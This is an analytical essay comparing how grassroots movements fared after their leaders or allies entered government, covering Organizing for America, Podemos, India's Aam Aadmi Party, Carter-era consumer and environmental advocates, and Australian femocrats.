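OFA started slowly. It collected about 31,000 stories from supporters during the economic stimulus debate, and otherwise raised money and held house parties. Plouffe had told the New York Times in January 2009 that OFA was not the kind of organization that asks people to call their member of Congress. When conservative protesters filled congressional town halls that August, many OFA staff had only just reached their states, and the Senate Finance Committee had not yet produced a bill for volunteers to support.

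Being part of the Democratic Party limited what OFA could do next. The senators whose votes Obama needed were Democrats, among them Max Baucus of Montana, who chaired the Finance Committee. The New Republic's *Disorganized*, written by Lydia DePillis during the fight, points out that the White House couldn't negotiate with Baucus while its own volunteers were attacking him at home. OFA ran advertisements asking viewers to call their representatives, but switched to thanking the representatives after some of them complained to the White House. It also said little about the public option, a government-run insurance plan that many volunteers wanted, because Obama might have to trade it away.

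Volunteers ran into the same caution locally. Brenda King, a travel agent in Cincinnati, was planning a day for supporters to wave placards at passing cars. Her state's OFA office liked the idea but could not give her material help without clearance from higher up.

On 20 October 2009 OFA finally organized a national day of calls to Congress and reported more than 315,000 calls. According to Washington Monthly, that figure included calls people had only pledged to make. Even if every pledged call was made, and each by a different person, fewer than one in six of the site's two million active members would have taken part. By the end of the year OFA also reported 238,000 personal stories about health care and more than 250,000 letters to newspapers.

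In *Are "Organizing for Obama" and Successor Mobilization Efforts Building a Robust Progressive Movement?*, Sidney Milkis, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, gives the most favourable account. He credits OFA with a central part in passing the Affordable Care Act in March 2010. That January, the Democrats had lost a Senate seat in Massachusetts, and with it the majority they needed to overcome a filibuster. White House aides advised Obama to postpone the bill, but OFA and other networks pressed him and wavering Democrats to go on. It is easy to believe that OFA pressed them, but less clear that it changed any votes, because Milkis relies on the organization's own tallies and on supporters who said the bill would have died without them.

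Washington Monthly argues that OFA was the wrong tool. Health reform in general was already popular. The dispute was over which of several bills would pass, and the White House did not want to offend any of their sponsors. On this view, OFA should have built up the Democratic Party for future elections. If so, Movement 2.0 might not have done much better in Congress, although it could have named Baucus in its advertisements.

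### Critics and defenders

Ganz had warned in 2009 that OFA would struggle because Democrats were off limits as targets. In *How Obama lost his voice, and how he can get it back*, published in the Los Angeles Times in November 2010, he went further and wrote that Obama "chose to demobilize the movement that elected him president". He told an audience that the White House saw its supporters as "a tiger you can't control", according to The Nation's *What's Become of Obama's Grassroots Political Movement?*

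Former staff from the campaign's New Media team tell a similar story in GOOD's *How The Cool Kids Killed Obama's Grassroots Movement*. Shant Mesrobian, who was drafting Obama's introduction to OFA at the time, says the White House thanked the volunteers and shut them out. His colleague Elijah Zarlin first thought of the decision as murder but later put much of it down to ignorance. The New Media staff lost influence to the political professionals after the election, so they have a grievance, but their account is useful for its description of hundreds of thousands of people emailing to ask how they could stay involved and getting no clear answer. More recently Patrick Gaspard, one of Obama's top political strategists, said he had strongly disagreed with the move into the DNC and regretted keeping quiet. *This Shor Smells Bad*, an issue of Sifry's newsletter The Connector, quotes him saying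 he had urged Zohran Mamdani, then New York's mayor-elect, to discuss the decision with Obama.

OFA's defenders point out that it had paid staff in all fifty states in its first year. The Nation's *Looking Back at One Year of Organizing for America*, by Ari Melber, says no party had previously run a permanent field programme to promote policy between elections, and reports OFA's claim that it attracted volunteers who had not worked on the campaign. In the Los Angeles Times' *Obama's ground-level supporters put to the test*, Bird defended the quiet style, saying that people had also told the campaign to be louder in its early days and that conversations between neighbours had won the election.

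The data analyst David Shor has a different defence. He says little was lost by closing down the 2008 voter persuasion programme, because research suggests it probably reduced Obama's vote. The study he relies on covered 56,000 voters in Wisconsin, and 80% of those assigned to a visit never spoke to a canvasser. Sifry rightly calls this a weak basis for the claim. Even if the claim were sound, it would be beside the point, because a base can be active without being good at persuading undecided voters.

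### What happened to the volunteers

The sharpest measured fall is in web traffic. Newsweek's *Obama's Web Troops Have Gone AWOL* (2010) reports ComScore's estimate that My.BarackObama.com had 4.2 million American visitors in September 2008 and 549,000 in September 2010, a fall of 87%. Both months came shortly before a national election, but the 2010 election was for Congress only, which attracts less interest. OFA had also dismantled the site's tools for self-organizing within a year, so supporters had less reason to visit even if they were still willing to work.

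Some of the fall would have happened under any arrangement. Donna Miller, a Wisconsin team leader who stayed with OFA, said in a story carried by KPBS (2010) that many people had expected change overnight and were put off by how ugly the process was. Unemployment was near 10% for much of that time. The antiwar movement, which OFA did not run, also shrank in those years.

Accounts differ on how much of the base was left by 2012. Sifry says Obama had to build a new campaign machine almost from scratch. Milkis and York (2017), in *Barack Obama, Organizing for Action, and Executive-Centered Partisanship*, found that enough key staff and volunteers had stayed for OFA to evolve without anyone having to reinvent it. They interviewed 25 people, mostly from OFA and its allies, and let them edit the notes, so their evidence leans towards those who stayed. MPR News' *In Iowa, Obama toils while GOP roars,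 then departs* (2011) describes one such person, Pat Walters, a 60-year-old insurance executive near Des Moines who had been organizing house parties and phone banks since 2009. *Groundbreakers*, a study by Elizabeth McKenna and Hahrie Han, puts the number of volunteers in the 2008 and 2012 campaigns at 2.2 million. This evidence suggests that the base did little between elections and largely returned when Obama was on the ballot again.

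After the 2012 victory, Obama's advisers moved the network out of the DNC and into a nonprofit called Organizing for Action (OFA). By then, leaving the party did little to change who made the decisions. When field organizers wrote to Obama asking him to reject the Keystone XL oil pipeline, OFA told staff and volunteers in talking points to support the president's agenda, which did not yet include opposing the pipeline. Zarlin was arrested at a protest against it. OFA laid off many of its staff after the 2014 elections and relied more on volunteers. In December 2018, HuffPost reported, it merged into a group campaigning against gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party.

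Milkis and York call OFA an example of "executive-centered partisanship", in which a party's supporters organize around a president and his programme. This describes OFA better than saying that it was killed or that it succeeded, because it explains why volunteers worked hard for Obama's re-election and much less for other Democrats, who lost 913 seats in state legislatures between 2008 and 2015. Sifry blames OFA's absorption for much of that loss and even for Donald Trump's victory. That explanation is shaky because, as Milkis and York note, the only president in 75 years whose party came close to such losses was Dwight Eisenhower, who had urged his own volunteers to join the Republican Party and build it up.

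### Podemos and its circles

Podemos ("We Can") grew out of the protests of 15 May 2011, when Spaniards angry about unemployment, cuts and corruption occupied city squares. The occupations ended within weeks, but neighbourhood assemblies and campaigns against evictions continued. In January 2014 a group of political scientists and anticapitalist activists launched the party with Pablo Iglesias, a university lecturer known from television debates. That May it won 8% of the Spanish vote for the European Parliament.

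Podemos's base was the circles, open local assemblies that anyone could join without paying dues. Hundreds formed within months. Anyone could also register on the party's website and vote on its leaders and policies. The two were in tension, because a circle required people to turn up and argue, while an online vote took a few minutes and favoured whoever was best known.

Podemos chose a centralized structure at its founding assembly in Madrid in October 2014, more than five years before it entered the national government. A group that included Pablo Echenique and Teresa Rodríguez proposed three spokespeople instead of one leader, with some seats on the governing council filled by lot from the party's circles. Pablo Iglesias wanted a single general secretary and said he would step aside if his plan lost. He told the assembly that "heaven is not taken by consensus" but by storm. His plan won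 about 80% of the online vote. Voters could then choose a whole list of council candidates with one click, and in November his list took all 62 elected seats. Íñigo Errejón, the party's chief strategist, defended this structure as an electoral war machine for an unusual moment when the old parties were weak.

The circles survived but had little left to decide, and many emptied during the 2015 and 2016 election campaigns. Nobody published a reliable count of attendance, though the party published figures for its online votes.

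| Online vote | Votes cast (approx.) | Share of those registered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014, party rules | 112,000 | 55% |
| November 2014, first leadership | 107,000 | 43% |
| February 2017, leadership and strategy | 155,000 | 34% |
| May 2018, whether Iglesias and Irene Montero should stay on | 188,000 | 39% |
| November 2019, coalition with the Socialists | 135,000 | 26% |
| May 2020, leadership | 59,000 | 11% |

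The percentages exaggerate the decline. Registration was free and people who lost interest stayed on the roll, so the share would have dropped even if the same people had kept voting. The number of votes is a better guide, and it rose until 2018. That year's vote was about a house in the hills outside Madrid that Iglesias had bought for about €600,000 with Montero, his partner and the party's spokeswoman in parliament. He had earlier criticized politicians for living apart from ordinary people. About 68% of voters backed the couple, but members had in effect been asked to approve the purchase or lose both leaders, so a vote can raise participation without giving members much power.

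### Podemos in government, 2020–2023

Podemos and its regional allies won 20.7% of the vote and 69 of the 350 seats in the lower house in December 2015. In June 2016 Podemos ran with the older United Left, and their joint list took 21.1%, with about a million fewer votes than the two had won separately six months earlier. The list fell to 14.3% in April 2019 and 12.9% that November, so the party had lost about two-fifths of its vote share before it held any national ministry. By then Errejón had lost a leadership struggle with Iglesias and left to run on a different list in Madrid.

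In January 2020 the joint list became the Socialists' junior coalition partner, with Iglesias as a deputy prime minister and Montero as equality minister. Anticapitalistas, the group to which Rodríguez belonged, opposed the coalition and left Podemos that spring. The online leadership vote in May drew fewer than half as many people as the vote on the coalition six months earlier. Entering office is only one possible explanation for the drop. Iglesias also faced no serious rival, Spain was in the middle of a pandemic, and some of those who would have voted against him had just left. The June 2021 contest to replace him drew about 53,000 votes, so participation did not recover once the worst of the pandemic had passed.

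In government, the partners won a minimum income scheme and large increases in the minimum wage. The public credited much of this to Yolanda Díaz, the labour minister, who was a Communist and not a member of Podemos. Iglesias resigned from the government in March 2021, ran for the Madrid regional parliament, won 7% of the vote and left politics. He had proposed Díaz as the left's next candidate for prime minister without asking the members, and she built her own alliance, Sumar.

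Podemos joined Sumar for the July 2023 election and won five of the alliance's 31 seats. Sumar's leader, Yolanda Díaz, left Podemos out of the new cabinet, and in December the party's deputies left Sumar's parliamentary group. One of the five resigned a month later, and her seat passed to another party. Podemos won 3.3% of the vote and two seats in the European election of June 2024. It has done better in some places as part of an alliance, and in Extremadura in December 2025 a joint list that included it won about 10%. Podemos once hoped to overtake the Socialists, but it has become a small party to their left that criticizes a government dependent on its votes.

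Street protest in Spain gives less support to the idea that taking office demobilized the movement. The official count of demonstrations peaked in 2012 and 2013 and then fell while Podemos was in opposition. Economic recovery and the end of the protest wave probably explain some of the decline, though many organizers had also moved from the squares into election campaigns. The housing platform that had fought evictions since 2009 stayed independent and kept blocking them under the coalition, even though one of its founders, Ada Colau, had been mayor of Barcelona since 2015.

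### From Hazare's fast to government in Delhi

In April 2011 Anna Hazare, a social activist, began a fast in Delhi to demand an ombudsman, or Lokpal, with power to investigate corruption among politicians and officials. Large crowds supported him that spring and again in August. Arvind Kejriwal, a former tax official, did much of the organizing for the campaign, called India Against Corruption. When parliament did not pass the law they wanted, Kejriwal decided to enter politics. Hazare refused, and the campaign split in 2012, before anyone from it had held office.

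Kejriwal launched the Aam Aadmi ("Common Man") Party (AAP) that November. Volunteers, including professionals who took leave from their jobs, went door to door in Delhi, and the party listed its donors on its website. It won 28 of the 70 seats in Delhi's assembly in December 2013. The party then asked residents by text message, online and at public meetings whether it should form a government with outside support from the Congress party. About three-quarters of the Delhi residents who replied said yes, and the AAP took power. Kejriwal resigned after 49 days because the assembly would not let him introduce his ombudsman bill.

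AAP ran more than 400 candidates in the 2014 national election and won four seats, all in Punjab. That failure started a quarrel among the party's leaders. Yogendra Yadav, a political scientist, and Prashant Bhushan, a lawyer who had helped draft the original ombudsman bill, said Kejriwal was making decisions alone. They wanted state branches to have more independence, and Bhushan objected to some of the candidates chosen for Delhi's next election. Both sides kept most of the dispute quiet until the Delhi election.

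In February 2015 AAP won 54% of the vote and 67 of the 70 seats. Within three weeks the leadership removed Yadav and Bhushan from the party's top committee. In late March the party's national council removed them from the executive. They said the chair had refused a secret ballot and that hired guards had roughed up their supporters. Kejriwal's side accused them of working for the party's defeat. AAP expelled them in April. It also replaced its internal ombudsman, a retired admiral who had criticized the leadership.

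### The volunteers and the anti-corruption law

Some AAP volunteers became legislators, advisers or party staff. Others followed Yadav and Bhushan into a new group, Swaraj Abhiyan, which worked on drought and farmers' incomes, and Yadav became one of the better-known leaders of the farmers' protests of 2020 and 2021. In January 2014 AAP had set out to enrol ten million members for free in under three weeks, so its membership claims are no guide to how many people were still active.

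The party had promised neighbourhood assemblies power over local spending, which would have given its volunteers a lasting role. The Delhi government planned nearly 3,000 assemblies but never granted them legal power. It focused on schools, clinics and cheap electricity and water, which were popular, and in 2020 AAP won 62 seats with almost the same share of the vote as in 2015. As under Correa in Ecuador, voters got these benefits directly from the state, without volunteers having to organize to obtain them.

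AAP's leaders tightened their control of the party. In 2016 it removed the list of donors from its website. In 2021 it dropped a rule in its constitution against holding the same post for more than two consecutive terms, which allowed Kejriwal to begin a third as national convener. In January 2022 it asked the public to vote by phone on its candidate for chief minister of Punjab. It said that 93% of more than two million responses favoured Bhagwant Mann, but no outside body checked the count.

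The movement's original demand for an ombudsman fared badly. India's parliament passed a national ombudsman law in December 2013, but the government did not appoint the first ombudsman until March 2019. Hazare had welcomed the law, while Kejriwal called it toothless. Delhi's assembly passed AAP's own bill in December 2015. Bhushan said it gave politicians too much influence over the ombudsman, and it never came into force because the national government did not approve it. Hazare fasted in Delhi again in 2018, but far fewer people came.

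AAP then faced corruption charges of its own. Investigators alleged that it had taken bribes in return for a 2021 liquor licensing policy. They arrested Kejriwal's deputy, Manish Sisodia, in 2023 and Kejriwal in March 2024, while he was chief minister. Both denied the charges, and their party called the case political revenge by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which ran the national government. Kejriwal resigned that September after getting bail. In February 2025 the BJP won Delhi with 48 seats to AAP's 22, and Kejriwal lost his own constituency. AAP's vote had fallen from 54% to 44%, only two points behind the BJP. Ten years in power, the arrests and constant obstruction by officials under the national government's control would have hurt any party, so the result is weak evidence that missing volunteers cost AAP the election.

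After its defeat in Delhi, AAP governed only Punjab, where it had won 92 of 117 seats in 2022. The party had lost many of its early organizers there before that victory. It removed its state convener in 2016 and its leader in the state assembly in 2018, and the assembly leader's supporters complained that the party's leadership in Delhi was running the state branch. After the Delhi defeat, Kejriwal put Sisodia in charge of the party in Punjab. AAP's vote share in the state had already fallen from 42% in 2022 to 26% in the 2024 national election. The state assembly's term ends in March 2027.

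### Centralizing before office

In all three cases, the leaders had gathered a good deal of control before they governed. The clearest case is Podemos, whose members approved a single dominant leader in 2014, and whose circles and vote had both declined before it entered government in January 2020. Entering government can explain less, mainly the departure of Anticapitalistas and some of the drop in online voting.

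Critics of Obama's campaign also described it as centrally controlled. In a December 2009 post quoted by the Washington Examiner's *A rejoinder to Micah Sifry's gentle tweak*, Sifry wrote that Obama's movement had never been as "bottom-up or people-centric as his marketing implied". Zephyr Teachout, who had worked on Howard Dean's 2004 presidential campaign, says Obama's campaign delegated tasks but not decisions. Ganz, who admired the campaign, observed that nobody in its inner circle had organized a movement. The volunteer teams were still extremely active under central control while there was an election to win. In a letter that Ganz reproduces, Staci Leigh O'Brien, a team leader in Wisconsin, attributed this to the common purpose, end point and obvious steps that the campaign had given volunteers. Winning removed all three, and once Obama was in office, the network could not pressure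 the most useful targets because they were Democrats.

DePillis argues that lasting grassroots organizations in the United States have usually come out of losing campaigns. Dean's defeat in 2004 led to Democracy for America, which by 2009 had 1.1 million members who chose the campaigns it spent money on. It had no president to protect and pushed hard for the public option. Four or five campaigns are a small sample, and it is easy to forget the losing campaigns whose supporters went home. Still, Dean and Obama shared several organizers, including Bird, so much of the difference in what their networks later did comes from who won.

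The effects of taking office are harder to separate out in AAP's case. The quarrel over Kejriwal's control of the party began in 2014, when he was out of office, but the expulsions came within weeks of a landslide so large that he no longer needed his critics. If the party had won a bare majority of 36 seats instead of 67, a few defectors could have brought him down.

The leaders of all three would say that they took control in order to win, and the record does not prove them wrong. In 2016 Yadav and Bhushan turned their group into a party, Swaraj India, with more open internal rules than AAP's, and it won no seats in Delhi's municipal elections the next year.

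## Consumer and environmental advocates in the Carter administration

When Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977, he gave senior posts to people who had spent years attacking federal agencies from outside. Most came from the public interest movement, groups that campaigned and sued on behalf of consumers and the environment. Most of these groups relied on paid lawyers and researchers, funded by foundations and small donors, so they had few volunteers to lose, unlike Obama's campaign or Podemos.

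### Small groups of experts

The lawyer Ralph Nader was the movement's best-known figure. His 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* blamed car makers for many road deaths, and he became famous when it emerged that General Motors had hired private investigators to discredit him. He then set up research groups in Washington and recruited young graduates, known as Nader's Raiders, to investigate federal agencies. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) reports that a third of Harvard Law School's 1969 graduating class applied to work for him. Other groups, such as the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), relied on lawsuits. One law centre with about a dozen employees held up construction of the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline for several years.

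The movement's allies in Congress did not need a base either. In *On the Side of the Angels*, Pertschuk (1981) recalls his years as a lawyer on the Senate Commerce Committee staff. In 1967 a Seattle paediatrician who had seen many burned children asked his senator for a law on flame-resistant clothing, and by December Congress had passed one despite the textile industry's threats. Pertschuk says a handful of senators and their staffs won such laws "without grassroots organization". He was one of those staff and may give them too much credit, but if he is broadly right, the movement had little to fall back on once Congress changed.

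Some older conservation groups did have a base. The Sierra Club had around 180,000 members in the late 1970s, and its local chapters organized hikes and campaigns.

### Who went in

| Appointee | Earlier role | Post under Carter |
|---|---|---|
| Joan Claybrook | head of Congress Watch, Nader's lobbying group | head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration |
| Carol Foreman | head of the Consumer Federation of America | assistant secretary of agriculture |
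| Michael Pertschuk | chief counsel, Senate Commerce Committee | chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| Eula Bingham | scientist who chaired a federal panel on coke-oven fumes | head of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration |
| James Moorman | director of the Sierra Club's legal defense fund | assistant attorney general |
| John Leshy | NRDC lawyer | lawyer at the Interior Department |
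| James Fallows | Nader researcher, then journalist | chief speechwriter |

Estimates of how many advocates joined the government vary with who counts as an advocate. *Environmental Activists Capture Washington*, a hostile article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, puts the number at fewer than 100 posts, including 14 key White House assistants. Nader sent a questionnaire to 60 high-level appointees. Mitgang (1977), an Associated Press reporter, wrote of "scores" of former Nader associates, but he included people working for Congress.

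Most of Nader's former associates who joined the government had already left his groups. Mitgang found that only Claybrook had moved directly from a Nader group to the government. Most of the others had gone to work for Carter's campaign or transition team first. Pertschuk came from the Senate and Bingham from a university, so no group lost its leader when they were appointed.

The environmental law groups lost working lawyers to the administration, though they could gain from having them inside. In September 1977 a judge ruled for NRDC in a suit over coal mining on federal land, a case Leshy had prepared before he joined the department NRDC was suing. The department then settled, giving NRDC, a private group, a formal say in which new coal leases went forward. Reason claims the settlement gave NRDC a veto, which the department's chief lawyer denied. "Veto" is too strong, because the court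 order Reason quotes let the department process 20 applications that both sides accepted and set out a procedure for cases where they disagreed.

### Claybrook and the air-bag rule

Claybrook had worked at the auto safety agency from 1966 to 1970. Before the Senate confirmed her, Mitgang reported that some of Nader's people were giving her three weeks to settle in before they started criticizing her.

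Claybrook's main task was a rule requiring cars to protect passengers automatically, with air bags or self-fastening belts. The previous administration had declined to require this. Her superior, Transportation Secretary Brock Adams, issued the rule on 30 June 1977, but it gave manufacturers until the 1982 model year for large cars and the 1984 model year for small ones. Claybrook had recommended the 1981 and 1982 model years, but she defended his decision in public.

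About seven months into her term, Nader called on her to resign. He argued in *Portrait of a Citizen Activist Turned Bureaucrat* that she ran the agency in name only, because she could hire or fire just ten of its more than 800 staff. Civil service rules protected many managers held over from the Nixon and Ford years. Adams's office had stopped her from hiring an investigator to examine the agency's enforcement work and from holding monthly press conferences. Her staff resisted her too. She later told Streetsblog that in 1978 the head of her rule-making office refused to draft a rule to make cars less dangerous to pedestrians. Experts on any technology, including AI, could face the same problem if they take over an agency whose staff they did not choose.

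Nader's second complaint would have applied even if Claybrook had controlled all 800. He thought a former advocate who defends a weak decision gives it credibility that an ordinary official could not. This resembles the loss of legitimacy that Holdo and Bengtsson associate with co-optation. He believed Claybrook could achieve more by building up citizen groups outside government.

Nader was right about the danger of a long delay. He predicted that neither Adams nor Claybrook would be in office when the deadline arrived, and the Reagan administration revoked the rule in October 1981. Under Claybrook's timetable, the first cars covered by the rule would have gone on sale before Reagan took office, making it harder to revoke. But in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the administration had not justified the revocation, and a new rule followed in 1984. The court could not have made that decision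 if Claybrook and Adams had never issued the original rule.

Los Angeles Times' *Who'll be your activist, citizen?* (2008) calls Claybrook largely responsible for driver-side air bags, which it estimates save almost 3,000 lives a year. It says every new car has had one since 1989, but manufacturers could still fit automatic belts instead for several years after that. A 1991 law ended that option, and Public Citizen's *Joan Claybrook* says she played a key role in persuading Congress to pass it. By then she was running Public Citizen, which Nader had founded, so she won part of the air-bag fight from outside government, as he had said she could.

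### Cohen's reply

Other advocates thought Nader was being unfair. David Cohen, president of Common Cause, a citizens' lobby with a large dues-paying membership, argued that advocates who became officials had to weigh competing demands and "administer the law as written, not as they would like it to be". He thought their old colleagues should not expect them to "jump through our hoops", just as they would not want former businessmen to do the bidding of industry. Feminists who entered government in Australia in the 1970s faced the same issue.

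In *When Consumer 'Outsiders' Become 'Insiders'*, which quotes Cohen, Nader objected that this treated citizens' groups as one more special interest. He wanted the movement to judge its former colleagues at least as strictly as other officials, because those colleagues knew more and had promised more.

Cohen was right about divided loyalty. If consumer groups may demand obedience from their former staff, so may car makers, and the movement had spent a decade attacking agencies for obeying industry. But his rule does not settle the air-bag dispute. The law let the secretary choose the date, so the earlier date Claybrook wanted would have been as lawful as the one Adams chose. The dispute was really about whether she should have defended a decision she had argued against. A subordinate who publicly contradicts her secretary usually loses her job, so Claybrook had to decide whether the post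 was worth keeping on those terms.

Nader's questionnaire, which 28 of the 60 appointees returned, asked whether they had set conditions before accepting their posts. About three-quarters had not, and superiors had reversed a major judgment by 41% of this group, compared with 14% of those who had set conditions. This is weak evidence that setting conditions helped, since only about seven people had set them and the 14% is probably one person. Appointees who could insist on conditions may also have had more influence to begin with.

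### Carter's economists

Claybrook's troubles with Adams were part of a wider conflict inside the administration. Carter wanted safer products and cleaner air, but he also wanted to reduce inflation and had promised to free Americans from overregulation. In March 1978 he ordered closer review of agencies' new rules. The political scientist Susan Tolchin describes how Carter's domestic policy adviser, Stuart Eizenstat, stopped a set of regulations because they had not completed the White House review.

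In *Do Corporations Have an Inside Track With This White House Pair?*, Nader accused Carter's economists of pressing the administration's health and safety regulators to do less. His example was a limit on cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers. Carter at first sided with the economists, but Bingham and the labour secretary appealed to him in person and kept most of the standard. An outside group could not have got that meeting so easily. Foreman also had some success at the Agriculture Department, which Time magazine noted she had once sued over the food-stamp programme she now ran. In 1977 Congress ended the rule that made poor families pay for part of their stamps.

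### The consumer agency bill

The movement's main aim in Congress was a new agency to represent consumers before other federal agencies and in court. A Washington Post article, reposted by Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2022), reports that the House or Senate had passed such a bill five times in seven years. It also reports that the public favoured the agency two to one in Harris polls. Carter and 150 organizations supported it. The Harvard Crimson's *Consumers Rain Nickels on Congress* reported that people had expected the bill to pass easily in 1977. The Heritage Foundation, which opposed the bill, also thought its chances in the House were fairly strong.

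The House rejected the consumer agency bill on 8 February 1978 by 227 votes to 189. The National Association of Manufacturers told its members that business deserved "all the credit" (message reproduced by Common Dreams, 2023). Nader, in *Post Mortem on the Consumer Agency's Defeat*, blamed business campaign money and said members of Congress had told him they agreed with the bill but could not risk offending donors. Rahall (1978), a West Virginia Democrat who opposed the bill, said taxpayers should not have to fund another bureaucracy to do what existing agencies ought to be doing.

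Claybrook's departure from Congress Watch less than a year before the vote may have hurt the bill, since she had a reputation as one of Washington's best lobbyists. But support in the House had been shrinking since well before Carter's election. The House had passed a version by 293 to 94 in 1974 and by only 208 to 199 in 1975, when members could vote for it knowing that President Ford would probably veto it. With Carter ready to sign, a yes vote would create the agency. Claybrook would have had to change about twenty votes to save the bill.

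### The FTC and the "national nanny"

Pertschuk took over the FTC, which polices unfair business practices, in spring 1977. The main inside account of what followed is his 1981 Berkeley lecture and the book that includes it, *Revolt Against Regulation*. In *Stoning the National Nanny*, Pertschuk (1981) admits that he began with an "illusory sense of political security".

In 1978, FTC staff proposed rules that would have banned most television advertising aimed at children. Foote and Mnookin (1980), in *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade*, point out that the staff relied mainly on the claim that such advertising was unfair, which had few legal precedents, rather than on the well-established ground that it was deceptive. A Washington Post editorial said the rules would turn the agency into a "great national nanny". The affected industries reportedly raised $16 million to fight the plan.

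Pertschuk had neglected Congress, although he had spent 14 years working there. He did not notice how many liberal members of the Commerce Committee had died, retired or lost their seats. When Joe Early, a Massachusetts congressman, asked what the FTC had ever done for the people of Worcester, Pertschuk could not answer. His staff searched the Worcester newspaper and found fifteen advertisements that showed local benefits from FTC action, such as discounts on Levi's jeans. Early became a supporter, but many House members had already committed to the first business lobbyist who came to see them. In late 1979 the House voted about two to one to kill a rule requiring funeral directors to list their prices.

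Consumer groups had become known for attacking agencies, including this one, which they now had to defend. Pertschuk notes that the Consumer Federation fought without Foreman and Congress Watch without Claybrook. The unions contributed the most lobbyists, 10 to 12 at any one time, and organizations of the elderly supplied letters from people angry about funeral prices. The defence therefore depended heavily on membership organizations. Pertschuk thinks television coverage, particularly a *60 Minutes* report shortly before the Senate debate, did more than lobbying. Carter promised to veto any bill that crippled the agency.

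The resulting law, the FTC Improvements Act of 1980, was a partial defeat. *The FTC in the 1980's* (Riegel 1981) lists the areas where Congress cut back the agency's authority, including funerals, children's advertising and product standards. Congress also gave itself a veto over FTC rules. The children's advertising plan died, but the FTC eventually issued a funeral price rule. Pertschuk writes candidly about his tactics but is much less willing to accept criticism of the rules. He concedes that the FTC proposed some of its rules too broadly, but calls most of the charges against it spurious.

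### Staff, members and demonstrators

The groups remained vocal after their colleagues took office. Paul Sabin's *Public Citizens* (2021), the main recent history, faults them for criticizing too much. Tocqueville 21's *Paul Sabin's "Public Citizens"* (2022) quotes him as saying that the advocates "held those in power up against a model of what they might be" and could not accept the compromises of governing. Their coolness towards Carter hurt his 1980 campaign. Sabin also argues that a decade of liberal attacks on government made Reagan's attack more believable. *Beyond "Big Government"*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, replies that Nader wanted stronger federal regulation and was not an unwitting ally of Reagan.

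There is less evidence on the groups' staff and income. The groups lost some experienced people, but they could hire replacements from the many young lawyers who wanted such work. Skilled lobbyists were harder to replace, as Pertschuk's remark about Foreman and Claybrook suggests. The FTC also hired Kathleen Sheekey, the Consumer Federation's lobbyist, though she then helped the coalition from inside the agency.

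Protest grew during Carter's term on at least one issue, nuclear power. On 6 May 1979 opponents held what Nader, in *What Carter Missed at the Capital*, calls the largest citizen demonstration in Washington since the civil rights and antiwar marches. He put the crowd at 100,000, including people who came on more than 600 buses. A few days earlier the White House had said that everyone there was too busy to attend. The morning after the demonstration, it invited the organizers to meet Carter, who told them that closing existing plants was "out of the question". Gus Speth, a founder of NRDC, was among Carter's advisers at the meeting.

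The accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, less than six weeks earlier, explains much of the turnout. The demonstration provides little evidence of how the appointments affected protest, because the movement had few allies in charge of nuclear policy. Reason magazine described the Department of Energy as the only department that Nader's associates did not control. The demonstration does show that advocates' supporters had not generally stopped protesting because their friends were in government.

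Membership in environmental groups grew fastest after Carter's appointees had left office. The Sierra Club's membership changed little under Carter, then rose from about 180,000 in 1980 to almost 350,000 in 1983. In 1981 the club collected more than a million signatures calling for the removal of James Watt, Reagan's interior secretary, who wanted to open more federal land to mining and drilling. The growth suggests that many people would pay to join once they felt threatened, and that they had less reason to join while sympathetic officials were in office. It does not show that the appointments weakened the club, since membership had not fallen under Carter. The club had also become better at recruiting by mail, and people who joined that way may have done nothing more than send a cheque.

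Consumer groups did not have a comparable surge, but they got some of their leaders back. Claybrook became president of Public Citizen in 1982 and stayed until 2009. Pertschuk remained at the FTC as an ordinary commissioner until 1984, then helped found the Advocacy Institute, which trained campaigners.

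## Feminist officials in Australia and elsewhere

Australian feminists planned some of the government offices in which they later worked, whereas Carter's appointees took over agencies that other people had designed. A lobby outside government wrote the proposals for the Australian offices. Australians called the feminists who worked in them "femocrats", a blend of "feminist" and "bureaucrat". Activists first used the word as a jibe, but many of the officials adopted it. Sawer (2004), in *Liberal Reformists or Hairy-legged Stalinists?*, describes them as bureaucrats skilled in gender analysis who checked how policies affected women and whether women benefited from public spending.

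### The adviser, the units and the lobby

Beatrice Faust and other women founded the Women's Electoral Lobby (WEL) in Melbourne early in 1972. It grew out of Women's Liberation, the more radical wing of the women's movement, and the two shared many members. Before that December's election, WEL surveyed the candidates for parliament on issues such as equal pay and contraception, and recruited women with no political experience to help. By 1974 it had 47 groups in country areas alone. Some country groups had wanted a conventional hierarchy, but city members defeated the idea at a national conference in January 1973, so WEL stayed a loose network, unlike South Africa's civics when they formed SANCO.

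Labor won the election after 23 years in opposition, and the new prime minister, Gough Whitlam, advertised for an adviser on women's issues. About 400 people applied. According to the Australian Women's History Network's *Working inside the system*, the press treated the search like a beauty contest and called the shortlisted women "Gough's supergirls". The job went to Elizabeth Reid, a philosophy tutor who felt she had a "moral obligation" to apply.

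Reid joined Whitlam's personal staff in April 1973. She had no department or budget of her own. She later described herself in *Revisiting the Revolution* as a revolutionary in a reformist job. She resigned in October 1975, after months of hostile press coverage and a proposal to move her from Whitlam's office to the public service.

The more lasting part of the structure was inside the bureaucracy. WEL's submissions called for women's units in both the federal and state governments. In 1974 the Prime Minister's Department set up a women's section, which Sara Dowse soon headed, and other departments later added units. The central office could see proposals on their way to cabinet, while the departmental units knew the detail of health, education or employment policy. Much of the central office's influence came from being in the Prime Minister's Department. In 1977 Malcolm Fraser's conservative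 government moved it to a minor department, and Dowse resigned. Bob Hawke's Labor government returned it to the Prime Minister's Department in 1983 as the Office of the Status of Women.

### Childcare from 1972 to 1984

WEL's original demands included free 24-hour childcare. Most of its first members had children, and they spent a lot of time writing submissions about childcare. Labor promised a large childcare programme before the May 1974 election, then postponed it a few weeks later to save money. Women's groups and Labor's own backbenchers protested, and the government restored part of the funding. Reid supported the programme from Whitlam's office, but her access to him had not prevented the postponement.

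Ten years later, the writer Anne Summers had more success as an official. In 1973 she had told a journalist that WEL was too occupied with childcare, which did not greatly interest her. She became head of the Office of the Status of Women in December 1983 and persuaded the Hawke government to promise 20,000 new childcare places in its 1984 election policy, which Sawer counts among her great coups.

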